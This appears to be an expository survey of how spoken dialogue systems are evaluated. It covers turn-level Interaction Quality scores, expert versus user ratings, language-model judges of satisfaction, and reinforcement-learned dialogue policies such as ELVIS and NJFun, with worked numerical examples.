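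A PARADISE-style linear equation explained 65% of the variance in the IQ scores, compared with 27–38% in the Communicator evaluations. Experts who follow rules and hear only the recording are probably easier to predict from a log than callers are. The weights were hard to interpret because the number of system turns had a large positive weight and the number of user turns a large negative one, although the two counts rise together. When Schmitt and colleagues rounded the equation's predictions to whole scores, its recall was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the support vector machine with selected features.

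When a classifier treats the five scores as unrelated classes, predicting 5 for a true 1 counts as no worse than predicting 2. El Asri, Khouzaimi and colleagues (2014), in *Ordinal Regression for Interaction Quality Prediction*, used a version of the support vector machine that accounts for the order of the scores. Its average error on the LEGO corpus was 0.45 points, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary classifier.

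### How much of the past matters

Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2016), in *Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation*, tested the three levels separately on the LEGO corpus using 38 of the automatic features.

| Features used | Unweighted average recall |
|---|---|
| Current exchange only | 0.328 |
| Last three exchanges only | 0.338 |
| Whole dialogue so far only | 0.443 |
| Last three exchanges and whole dialogue | 0.466 |
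| All three levels | 0.475 |

Totals for the whole dialogue contributed most, and features of recent exchanges also helped. Once the program had both, features of the current exchange added almost nothing, and the difference was not statistically significant. After adding separate counts for system and user turns, Ultes and colleagues raised recall from 0.495 with a window of three exchanges to 0.549 with nine, but longer windows did worse. They attribute this pattern to the bus service, where a successful call takes at least nine exchanges.

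They conclude that users remain aware of the whole dialogue, including its beginning. The data can't show this, because the scores came from experts whose guidelines required them to keep the history in mind.

For years, models designed for sequences had no advantage, even though each score depends on the one before. Hidden Markov models, which treat the score as a hidden state that changes from exchange to exchange, reached a recall of only 0.44. Ultes and Minker showed that the difficulty lay in estimating the previous score. A classifier had a recall of 0.82 when given the true score of the previous exchange, but only 0.43 when it had to use its own estimate.

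The best combination of a hidden Markov model and an ordinary classifier reached 0.61, slightly above the 0.60 of the classifier alone. A hand-written table of transition probabilities, which let the score move by only one point at a time, raised the recall of a support vector machine from 0.495 to 0.506, while probabilities estimated from the corpus lowered it slightly. The hand-written table resembles the guidelines' rule on the size of changes, so the model may have gained mainly by imitating the guidelines.

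*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) used a neural network that reads the exchanges of the call so far in both directions and learns which matter most. The network received only features of single exchanges and had to learn any longer-term patterns from them. Its recall was at first an implausibly high 0.75, because the usual test procedure put exchanges from the same call in both the training and the test data. The input for exchange 12 of a call contains nearly the same history as the input for exchange 11, and the two exchanges usually have the same score, so the network could do well by memorizing calls.

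When Ultes kept each call entirely within either the training or the test data, the network's recall fell to 0.54, and that of an older support vector machine fell from 0.55 to 0.44. The network's estimates were within one point of the experts' score at 94% of exchanges, compared with 86% for the older model. Sequence models therefore improved on the hand-made totals, though a flaw in the tests hid part of the evidence. Ultes describes the flawed procedure as traditional, so the 0.58 from 2011 is probably too high for new calls.

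Human raters reach about 0.69 on the same measure, but this figure is also inflated because each rater is compared with a median calculated partly from that rater's own score.

### Experts against callers

In 2013, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker tested whether the experts' scores matched those of users. In a laboratory, 38 people made 128 calls to a Let's Go system and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 during the calls. Experts then rated the same 2,897 exchanges. The two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.5 and a rank correlation of 0.66, but they also differed significantly. Based on this correlation, *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* calls IQ a valid substitute for user satisfaction.

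That reading is generous, because a rank correlation of 0.66 means that either set of ratings accounts for about 44% of the variance in the ranks of the other. Every dialogue also started at 5 for both users and experts, which by itself produces some agreement in the opening exchanges. The users gave running scores in a laboratory, so the study doesn't show how well IQ matches a questionnaire answered after the call.

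The strongest reason to doubt that IQ can stand in for user satisfaction is that it leaves out some of what makes callers satisfied. Schmitt and colleagues wanted experts to ignore the system's voice and the caller's attitude, and the guidelines let a rater treat an out-of-scope request as a completed task. A call can therefore get an excellent IQ score even if the caller dislikes the voice, gets no bus time and never calls again. Ultes and Minker acknowledge a related worry, that the scores may change smoothly only because of the guidelines. They reply that IQ is strongly related to ratings from users, who had no such guidelines. This supports a general link between IQ and satisfaction, but doesn't show that a caller's satisfaction also changes one point at a time.

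Ultes, Schmitt and Minker also tried to predict users' scores with models trained on experts' scores. Five types of classifier reached recalls of 0.34 or 0.35, whereas the same types trained on users' scores reached between 0.36 and 0.50. Experts' scores were thus a poor basis for predicting an individual caller's score. They still recommend expert ratings for most purposes, because these are cheaper, easier to predict from the log (a recall of up to 0.55) and similar enough to users' ratings.

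How well expert ratings can stand in for user satisfaction depends on why they are easier to predict. If users mostly make the same judgement as experts but with more noise, expert ratings are a cleaner measure of satisfaction. But users may also respond to things that neither the log nor the expert captures, in which case expert ratings are easier to predict because they leave those things out. The 2013 study can't distinguish between these explanations, but asking users to rate their own calls again from recordings would show how noisy their ratings are.

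### Beyond the bus line

Schmitt and colleagues hoped that a model trained on Let's Go would work for other systems, because its most useful features are not specific to bus information. But a support vector machine trained on the 2006 calls did poorly even on a later version of the same service. Its recall on the 2007 calls was 0.33, compared with 0.46 for one trained and tested on the 2007 calls.

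Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore, in *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs*, applied the guidelines to 120 calls to commercial customer service systems, half about devices and half about hospitality. Their two raters agreed about as well as the LEGO raters had. A model trained on bus calls predicted the scores for the device calls almost as well as a model trained on device calls (rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.53), but did much worse on the hospitality calls (0.37 against 0.57). Only about 20 of the roughly 420 exchanges in the device calls scored 1 or 2, so the study provides little evidence about predicting bad calls.

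The guidelines themselves worked less well for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people pursued 30 set goals across eight kinds of service. They rated each response for half of the goals and the interaction so far for the other half. Annotators then rated the same turns both ways.

| What the annotators rated | Correlation among annotators | Correlation with users' ratings |
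|---|---|---|
| The single response | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| The interaction so far (IQ) | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Part of the difficulty was deciding which exchanges "so far" covered. The IQ guidelines tell raters to judge each independent query separately, so the annotators had to mark where each new query began. They agreed on this with a kappa of only 0.16, according to *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), a fuller account of the study. A caller to a bus information line usually wants one thing, so everything said since the greeting is relevant. But someone who asks Alexa for a song and then for the weather may be starting afresh or may still be annoyed about the song, and an outside listener can't easily tell which.

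## Estimating a conversation's rating from ratings of its turns

A designer can use scores for each exchange to find where a call went wrong, but needs a single score per call to compare two systems. The obvious choices are the average, lowest and last of the exchange scores. The table below gives all three for invented calls to a timetable service, in which a rater scored each of six system replies from 1 to 5.

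| Call | Scores | Average | Lowest | Last | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | The system misheard the departure city, corrected it and found the right train. |
| 2 | 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | The system got both cities right, then failed to understand the time of travel and gave up. |
| 3 | 5, 4, 1, 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | The system kept misunderstanding the date and said a courteous goodbye without naming a train. |

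The first caller got his train and probably rates the call well, while the other two did not get one. All three calls have the same average score and the same lowest score. The last score distinguishes the first call from the second but not from the third, because a polite goodbye is a good reply even when the call has failed.

Giving later replies more weight works better here. If the weights rise from 1 for the first reply to 6 for the last, the three calls score 3.7, 2.3 and 2.9. But these weights are arbitrary, and choosing the right ones would require callers' ratings of whole calls.

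If each score covers the call so far, as in Interaction Quality, the last score is by definition the rating of the whole call. Raters then have to combine all the exchanges so far in their heads each time they give a score, which the Alexa annotators could not do consistently. Scores for single replies are easier to give, but they still have to be combined somehow into a rating of the call.

### Noisy scores

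Bell Labs researchers had untrained raters score their travel system turn by turn. According to *Spoken Dialogue Evaluation for the Bell Labs Communicator System*, the results suggest that subjective measures of dialogue quality may be hard to reproduce.

Rating errors distort some ways of combining scores more than others. Suppose a system deserves a 4 at each of twelve exchanges, and a rater's score is equally likely to be one point too low, correct or one point too high. The average of the twelve scores will usually fall within a quarter of a point of 4. The lowest score will be 3 in 99% of such calls, because one low rating is enough to produce it. The last score will be wrong two times out of three. An evaluator may therefore prefer the average because it is more stable, even if callers judge a call by its worst moment or its end.

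### A judgement that moves with the call

*Modeling User Satisfaction with Hidden Markov Models* (Engelbrecht, Gödde and colleagues, 2009) treated a user's opinion as something that changes during the call. In the study, 25 people used a restaurant information system for the German city of Bochum, with a hidden operator playing recorded prompts. The operator followed five scripts, so everyone met the same misunderstandings and awkward prompts at the same points. After every turn, users rated the interaction on a number pad, using a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent".

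Because many people rated the same dialogue, the researchers could predict the share of users who would give each rating, instead of a single score. In their hidden Markov model, the hidden states are the five ratings. The probability of rating *r* after turn *t* is

*p*ₜ(*r*) ∝ *b*(*e*ₜ | *r*) × Σₛ *p*ₜ₋₁(*s*) × *a*(*s*, *r*),

where *a*(*s*, *r*) is the probability that a user moves from rating *s* to rating *r*, and *b*(*e*ₜ | *r*) is the probability of the events at this turn, such as a recognition error, when the rating is *r*.

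Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only two ratings, good and bad, that 80% of users are content before a turn, and that 90% of users keep their opinion from one turn to the next. Before we know what happened in the turn, the expected share of content users is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Now suppose the system misunderstands the user, which happens to 20% of content users and 60% of discontented ones. The expected share of content users falls to (0.74 × 0.2) / (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.6) = 0.148 / 0.304, or about 49%.

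The best model for the original dialogues used misunderstandings, the type of confirmation and task success. The researchers measured its error by squaring the difference between the predicted and actual share of users who gave each of the five ratings, adding up the squares and averaging over turns. The error was 0.028, compared with 0.120 for a baseline that always predicted the overall distribution of ratings. On two new dialogues, rated by colleagues from the researchers' laboratory, the model's error was 0.073 and the baseline's was 0.158. Part of the increase in the model's error came from the change of raters. The colleagues were unusually comfortable with technology, and retraining the model on the half of the original users most like them reduced its error to 0.067.

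Users' ratings rose when a dialogue went well again after an error. But the model sometimes predicted ratings that were too high, and Engelbrecht and colleagues suggest that people lower their ratings more readily after a long run of trouble. Users may then seem to have forgotten an error until the next one occurs. If so, neither the average nor the last score describes how users judge a call, because the effect of an error depends on what preceded it.

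The model carried the previous rating forward, but not the reasons for it, so it could not distinguish a user who had always rated the system "fair" from one whose rating had returned to "fair" after three errors. The researchers could add earlier errors as features, and one version included the error from the previous turn, but they had too little data to cover a longer history.

### Working backwards from the overall rating

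In *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings*, Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues (2010) tried to infer the ratings of individual turns from the rating of the whole dialogue, because rating every turn takes much more work than rating a dialogue once.

They worked with two collections of typed conversations in Japanese. In one, people discussed their likes and dislikes about animals with a dialogue system. In the other, one person listened attentively to another. An annotator read the conversations and rated them from 1 to 7 for smoothness, closeness and, depending on the collection, willingness to continue or good listening. She rated 180 animal conversations and all 1,260 listening conversations as a whole. For about 100 conversations of each kind, she also gave a rating after each turn by the system or the listener, without looking ahead.

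The method starts from labels for what each utterance does, such as asking a question or giving a reason for an opinion. The researchers trained seven small hidden Markov models, one for each overall conversation rating from 1 to 7. They then joined the seven into one large model, found the part each utterance had most probably come from, and gave the utterance that part's rating.

Greetings and other routine utterances occur in good and bad conversations alike, so forcing a rating on them adds errors. The researchers therefore added a model for behaviour common to all ratings, and utterances that it accounted for took the rating of the previous utterance. Without this model, the simplest version did worse than random guessing on every quality.

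| Method | Ratings matched, animal conversations | Ratings matched, listening conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14% | 14% |
| Best model trained on overall ratings | 18–20% | 21–26% |
| Model trained on ratings of turns | 28% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover the three qualities that the annotator rated. The middle row shows the version of the model with the most matches overall. Its average error was between 1.6 and 1.9 points, which is large on a seven-point scale. Random guessing is also a weak standard. A program that always guessed the most common rating might have done better, but Higashinaka and colleagues did not test one.

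The weak results probably have two causes. Labels for utterance types contain limited information about quality, since even the model trained on ratings of turns missed most ratings. The method also assumes that a conversation rated 6 consists largely of behaviour typical of a 6, which is not always true. In one printed excerpt, the annotator rated three of the listener's turns 5 or 6 on all three qualities, but rated the whole conversation 7 on each. The rest of the conversation may explain the gap. The rule for rating turns may also have contributed, because every sequence started at a neutral 4 and the early ratings would lower an average.

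The study used only one annotator, so it also doesn't show whether another reader would have given similar ratings. Higashinaka and colleagues say they still have to test their models on other raters.

### Adding turn scores to an estimate of the whole

Amazon's researchers had both kinds of rating from users of Alexa. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas set out the Response Quality scale, on which annotators rate each reply without keeping track of the quality of the dialogue so far. These are the annotation instructions, slightly shortened:

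- **1, terrible:** The system fails to understand the request.
- **2, bad:** It understands the request but does nothing to satisfy it.
- **3, OK:** It partly satisfies the request or explains how the user can get what he wants.
- **4, good:** It satisfies the request, but with too much information or after extra turns.
- **5, excellent:** It satisfies the request completely and efficiently.

Annotators heard the whole conversation and could consider what the user did next. If she rephrased her request, the previous reply had probably failed. The scores are simpler than running scores, but they still depend on the surrounding conversation. These single-response ratings matched Alexa users' own ratings much better than IQ scores did.

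The researchers then collected ratings of 30,500 replies and trained a program on 60% of them. Its inputs included whether the next request paraphrased the current one and whether the reply contained an apology. Its scores correlated with the annotators' at about 0.8 for services in its training data and 0.67 for a service left out of it.

Ten people, half of them new to Alexa, worked through 40 goals that needed several exchanges, such as finding a favourite film's cast and playing its soundtrack. They rated their satisfaction with each dialogue from 1 to 5 when it ended, which produced 1,042 ratings. The researchers predicted these ratings from measures of the dialogue, first without the average of the estimated turn scores and then with it. They tried lasso, a form of linear regression, and three kinds of model based on decision trees.

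| Model | Accuracy without turn scores | Accuracy with turn scores | Correlation without turn scores | Correlation with turn scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 73% | 78% | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Decision tree | 64% | 73% | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 67% | 71% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Gradient boosting | 68% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Accuracy is the share of dialogues that the model correctly classified as satisfactory (3 or higher) or unsatisfactory. The paper's headline result is that gradient boosting's accuracy rose from 68% to 79%. All four models improved, and the average turn score was the most important predictor in the gradient boosting model, so scores of single replies help predict the rating of the whole dialogue.

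The headline gain was eleven points, from 68% to 79%. But the best model without turn scores, lasso, reached 73%, so turn scores raised the best accuracy by only six points. The test set held about 104 dialogues, and the confidence intervals for 68% and 79% overlap. The researchers also split the dialogues at random, so the same ten people supplied both training and test ratings, and accuracy for new users may be lower.

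The correlation for gradient boosting hardly changed. Correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the ratings, regardless of whether they are all too high or too low. Without turn scores, the model may therefore have ranked the dialogues nearly as well but put more of them on the wrong side of the line between 2 and 3. Even the best correlation, 0.60, accounts for only 36% of the variance in users' ratings, which is within the range of the PARADISE equations for telephone services.

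Bodigutla and colleagues tested only the average turn score, so their study can't show whether users form an overall opinion by averaging. The average is a useful predictor, but the lowest or last turn score might have predicted users' ratings better. The researchers could have checked this with the data they already had, by adding each score to the model separately and comparing the errors on unseen dialogues.

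In *IQ-Net*, Ling, Yao and colleagues (2020), also at Amazon, argue for continuing to rate individual turns. A score for the whole dialogue may miss frustration in the middle, it often doesn't show the cause, and the boundaries between sessions with an assistant like Alexa are uncertain. Their program labels each reply as defective or not based on the request, the reply and the user's next request. For example, if Alexa can't find "three little ducks" and the user then asks for "five little ducks", the first reply was defective.

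Their approach suits a request for a song, which one exchange can complete, better than a timetable call, in which a caller can receive several acceptable replies and still not find a train. The program also gets much of its evidence from the user's next request. Ling and colleagues note that defects are hard to detect when the assistant gives a complete but wrong answer and the user gives up without rephrasing.

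### Language models as readers of the transcript

With a language model, an evaluator can skip both the hand-made features and the rule for combining scores, and instead give the model the whole transcript and ask how satisfied the user was. *CAUSE* (2024) tested this with two open models, Zephyr and Mistral, with a few rated examples in the prompt. It cited a 2023 finding that ChatGPT could match systems trained on labelled dialogues. The approach was attractive because it would save researchers the cost of collecting training examples.

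SPUR, a method published the same year, repeatedly prompts a language model to extract criteria from sample conversations, then uses those criteria to judge new ones, according to *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025). People can at least read the criteria, whereas simply asking a model for a score doesn't produce any.

SPUR predicts only "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* treated scores in a band around zero as neutral to compare it with methods that also predict neutral. The labels in that comparison also differ from a caller's own rating. A conversation counted as satisfied when the system resolved the user's queries and achieved their goals, which is closer to task success than to satisfaction.

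Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, used a DeepSeek model to rate each reply from 1 to 5 in 378 conversations where people had asked other language models for help with programming. To check these ratings, reviewers looked for signs of the user's opinion, such as thanks or a complaint about an error, and agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. The paper doesn't correct this figure for chance. The users never rated anything, so the figure measures agreement between two outside readers, the model and the reviewers.

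By these scores, satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer. Bug fixing made up 11.5–15.1% of the tasks in conversations of two to four turns, but about a quarter by the fifth and sixth turns. Conversations that started badly rarely recovered. A long conversation about code was therefore often a sign of trouble, as was a long call about a simple train journey.

The researchers doubted that scores of single replies could capture how frustration builds up, so they had students rate 112 whole conversations. The students agreed with each other more than 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, tended to rate satisfaction higher than the students did, and SPUR's estimates were also biased.

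The students' ratings are a questionable standard, however. The researchers told the students to give more weight to recent turns, following the recency effect, so the ratings already reflect one assumption about how turns combine. A model that weighed all turns equally would look biased when compared with these ratings, even if real users also weighed all turns equally. Zhang and colleagues had to use outside raters because their public collections contain no overall ratings from users.

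### When users rate their own turns

In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had users rate their own conversations instead of using outside raters. They asked 115 Chinese speakers to plan meals, gifts, trips or learning with language-model assistants. After each conversation, the participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5. Since they already knew how the conversation had ended, a useful final plan may have improved their opinion of earlier replies.

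The researchers then tested whether a program could predict these ratings for 6,474 replies to 90 users. In their own evaluator, a language model first summarizes how the user rated replies in other kinds of task, including what separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5. The model then rates the new replies using that summary. Finally, the program adjusts the ratings to match the user's rating habits. For example, if a user has given 4 or 5 to nine replies out of ten, only about the lowest-ranked tenth of the new replies receive a 3 or less.

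| Evaluator | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for dissatisfied replies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language models without the user's history | 0.16–0.21 | 0.17–0.27 |
| SPUR-style scoring guide | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Score of the most similar earlier reply to the same user | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Evaluator with a summary of the user's past ratings | 0.36 | 0.37 |

F1 combines the share of flagged replies that were dissatisfying with the share of dissatisfying replies that the program flagged. A perfect program scores 1. In the full collection, about 16% of replies received a 3 or lower. If the test set was similar, a program that flagged every reply would score about 0.27, and most of the prompted models did no better.

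Copying the user's score for a similar earlier reply came close to the best correlation without judging the new reply. Much of what the evaluators predicted was therefore how generously a particular person rates. This fits Engelbrecht and colleagues' decision to predict a distribution of ratings, since people rate the same reply differently. A model that knows nothing about the user can at best estimate the average person's rating.

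Larger models helped somewhat. On a subset of 20 users, the correlation rose from 0.34 with Qwen3-8B, the model used for the table, to 0.42 with GPT-5.4-mini. None of the judges was a flagship model, so stronger models might do better. The study was also limited to planning tasks, and most participants were students.

Wang and colleagues use their evaluator to compare language models. Each model writes one reply at a fixed point in an old conversation, and the evaluator estimates how the original user would have rated it. The comparison is fair because every model replies to the same conversation. But the conversation never continues from the new reply, so the benchmark can't detect a reply that would have confused the user three turns later. The DARPA groups had made a similar trade-off when they reset their systems after each question.

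Wang and colleagues justify rating turns partly by arguing that a few key turns may dominate the final experience. Their data on turns don't test this, but they also tried a version of the evaluator on a separate collection in which users had rated complete sessions. The best correlation was 0.28, and F1 for dissatisfied sessions was 0.52. Results from the two collections can't be compared directly because the second had no user profiles and no ratings of turns to learn from. The researchers attribute the low correlation to session ratings compressing many effects into a single score.

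## Training a dialogue policy on a reward for the whole conversation

A dialogue system can learn from a single score for a whole call, even though the score doesn't show which turn went wrong. Over hundreds of calls, some of the dialogue manager's choices lead to good endings more often than others. Reinforcement learning can find those choices by treating the score as a reward and searching for the dialogue policy with the highest average reward. Like most researchers of their time, Danieli and Gerbino had designed their policies by hand. They compared two, and testing each further policy would have required another round of callers.

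### A conversation as a series of decisions

In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) argued that designing a dialogue is an optimization problem in which the designer's objective combines whichever qualities of a dialogue matter for the service. With some assumptions about probabilities and costs, they could describe any dialogue system as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with uncertain results. For a timetable service, the process would have the following parts.

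- A state summarizes the call so far, for example "departure city heard with low confidence, arrival city unknown".
- An action is the system's next move, such as asking for the arrival city, confirming the departure city or searching the database.
- Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. They depend on what callers reply and on what the recognizer makes of it.
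- A reward is a number that the system receives after an action. It can be zero until the call ends.

The return is the sum of all the rewards in one call, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the call got there. The state must therefore include everything from earlier in the call that still matters. If callers lose patience at the sixth repair, the state must include the number of repairs, or the model will treat the first and the sixth alike. A complete record of the call would satisfy this condition, but hardly any two calls would then share a state, so the system could rarely average results across calls.

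### When a confirmation pays for itself

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system earns 20 for a successful call and loses 1 for every turn. It has heard "Torino" but isn't sure. If it confirms the city, 90% of calls succeed and the rest of the call takes 8 turns. If it moves on without confirming, 60% succeed and the rest takes 5 turns. The expected returns are

Confirming: 0.9 × 20 − 8 = 10

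Not confirming: 0.6 × 20 − 5 = 7.

The system should confirm only if a success is worth more than 10 turns, because confirming adds three turns and raises the success rate by 30 percentage points (3/0.3 = 10). If a success is worth 9 turns, not confirming is better, with a return of 0.4 rather than 0.1. If a success is worth 8, both returns are negative, and the system should hang up immediately if it can.

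The same calculation applies to the calls made by Danieli and Gerbino's volunteers. Agent A succeeded in 26.6 percentage points more of its calls than agent B but took nine more turns per call, so A is better only if a success is worth more than about 34 turns. The designer decides how much a success is worth when choosing the reward, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then finds the policy that maximizes that reward.

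### Passing the reward back to earlier turns

The system also has to decide what to do long before the call ends. For this it uses the value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and makes the best available choices afterwards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *R* is the immediate reward and *P* is the probability of reaching the next state *s*′. The sum runs over all next states, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in each. The researcher estimates *P* by dividing the number of times action *a* in state *s* led to *s*′ by the number of times the system took *a* in *s*. The algorithm starts with rough values and applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. With each pass, the reward at the end of the call affects the values of states one step further back.

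In the example, the doubtful "Torino" state is worth 10, because the system would choose to confirm. Now go back to the system's opening question, and suppose that a call in which it heard the city clearly is worth 14. An open question, "How may I help you?", takes two turns and leaves the system with a clear result half the time and a doubtful one half the time. A series of narrow questions takes four turns and gives a clear result 90% of the time. The values are

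Open question: 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 10

Narrow questions: 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 − 4 = 9.6.

The open question is slightly better. But if the system never confirmed, the doubtful state would be worth only 7, making the open question worth 8.5 and the narrow questions 9.3. The value of an opening question therefore depends on what the system does later, which a judge who sees only the opening question can't know.

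### When the system can't be sure what the caller said

The Markov decision process assumes that the system's current state is known, which is not the case when the system has misheard the city. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put the word error rate in places such as public spaces and cars at 15–30%, and review systems that use a partially observable Markov decision process instead. Such a system keeps a belief state, a probability for every possible state, and chooses its action based on the whole distribution. After each reply, it multiplies each state's old probability by the probability of the recognizer's output given that state, allowing for any change in the caller's goal, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose Torino and Trento start out equally likely. The first result favours Trento by 0.6 to 0.4, and the system asks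 again. The second favours Torino by 0.7 to 0.3. The products are 0.18 for Trento and 0.28 for Torino, so Torino's probability is now 61%. A caller who keeps repeating the city will eventually be understood, provided that the right city keeps appearing among the recognizer's guesses. Exact calculation is impossible at realistic sizes, since the states, actions and observations can each number more than ten billion. Practical systems therefore choose actions based on a summary of the belief state, typically 5 to 25 features.

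### ELVIS: a reward from the PARADISE equation

Walker had suggested in 1993 that a system could learn its dialogue strategy by reinforcement, but she had no satisfactory way to score the end of a call. The score had to reflect both whether the call succeeded and how much effort it took the caller, and she thought that satisfaction alone didn't reflect the need to complete the task. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) used a PARADISE equation, fitted to callers' survey answers, as the reward for the final state and set all other rewards to zero.

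She built a version of ELVIS, the telephone email reader, that chose at random between strategies in three situations:

- To manage the conversation, ELVIS either told callers what they could say at each step (system initiative) or let them make a request in their own words and stepped in only when they had trouble (mixed initiative).
- To summarize a folder, it gave both sender and subject, chose one of them according to the context, or asked the caller which to use.
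- When several messages matched a request, it listed them and started reading the first, only listed them, or listed them and told the caller what to say to hear one.

ELVIS needed 13 variables to run a call, and their values can combine in 110,592 ways. For learning, Walker kept only four variables: whether the system knew the caller's name, who had the initiative, how far the task had progressed, and whether the caller wanted to read or summarize. That left 18 states and about a million possible policies. Seventy-three people made three calls each, for a total of 219 training dialogues.

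The fitted reward, with every measure in standard deviations, was

Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections.

Completion is whether the caller believed the task was done. Interruptions are the share of turns in which the caller interrupted the system, and rejections are the share in which the system said it hadn't understood. The equation explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, and an average of 38% in calls that weren't used to fit it.

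A reward can contain mistakes that a learner would exploit. The positive weight on rejections rewards ELVIS for telling callers that it didn't understand them. The weight is probably a side effect of the recognition score, whose calculation also used rejections. It could do little harm because Walker hadn't let ELVIS vary how it handled rejections, but a system that could vary this might have learned to reject clear speech.

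The learned policy used system initiative and immediately started reading the first matching message. Its summaries gave both sender and subject early in the task, and later gave only one of the two, chosen by the system. Walker tested the policy with the later summary style throughout, because ELVIS could track the caller's progress only when the experimenter had set the task. Six new users made 18 test calls.

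| Average per call | Training, system initiative | Training, mixed initiative | All training calls | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey total | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Callers who thought they had finished | 87% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Caller's turns | 21.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Elapsed time | 339 s | 296 s | 312 s | 369 s |

Satisfaction rose significantly, from 27.5 to 31.7 (*p* = 0.047), but the lower score came from a system that picked its strategies at random, which a designer would be unlikely to release to the public. Calls with system initiative averaged 28.9 in training, so that choice alone could account for 1.4 of the 4.2 points. The rest may come from the other choices or from the particular six people who did the testing.

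The table also shows how the policy followed the reward. Recognition had twice the weight of completion in the reward, and ELVIS recognized callers' speech much better when it told them what to say. Call length had no weight, and the test calls were about a minute longer than the training calls. Callers didn't seem to mind, although duration had the largest weight of any measure in the 2001 Communicator data.

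Walker pointed out that using task completion as the reward would have shown no difference between the strategies, because callers could finish the tasks with any of them. She also noted that the policy might not carry over to other settings, because all the callers were new to ELVIS, their folders held few messages, and reading the first message at once did little harm only because callers could interrupt. She acknowledged that researchers could have compared so few strategies with an ordinary experiment, and said her aim was to test whether the method worked.

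### NJFun: a reward for getting the task exactly right

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. NJFun needed an activity, a town and a time of day. It learned how openly to ask for the activity and the town, and whether to confirm each of the three items after hearing it. It always asked for the time of day with a narrow question.

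The state had seven features, including the item in question, the recognizer's confidence, the number of attempts and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. Only 62 states could occur. In 42 of them the system could choose between two actions, which gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. Singh and colleagues made the obvious choices by hand. For instance, NJFun could not say goodbye at the start of a call, unlike the system in Levin and colleagues' simulations.

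In the training phase, NJFun chose its actions at random in those 42 states. Its designers had worded the prompts so that any sequence of choices made sense to a caller. Fifty-four AT&T employees made 311 complete calls, following six set tasks such as finding a winery near Lambertville that opened in the morning. The reward was 1 if the system searched the database for exactly the right activity, town and time, and −1 otherwise.

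The 311 calls can be used to evaluate many policies because the method evaluates actions within states rather than whole policies. Each call provides evidence about every state it passes through, whatever the system did in other states. About half of the calls began with the open greeting and half with the directive one, so there was plenty of evidence on that choice. There was less near the end of the call, where callers reached each of eight states fewer than ten times.

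NJFun's learned policy began with "How may I help you?" and asked narrower questions if it had to ask again. It confirmed mainly when the recognizer's confidence was low, but the threshold varied with the item and the earlier dialogue. ELVIS had learned the opposite opening, but the two results needn't conflict, since ELVIS had to keep the same style for the whole call and NJFun could ask a narrower question when an open one failed.

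Twenty-one other employees then made 124 calls to the system with the learned policy. The share of calls completed correctly rose from 52% to 64%, but the increase just missed the usual threshold of significance (*p* = 0.059).

| Measure | Range | Training | Learned policy | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
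| Correct items in the database query | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's verdict: good, so-so or bad | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "It was easy to find the place" | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "I knew what I could say" | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| "NJFun understood what I said" | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| "I'd use NJFun regularly" | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

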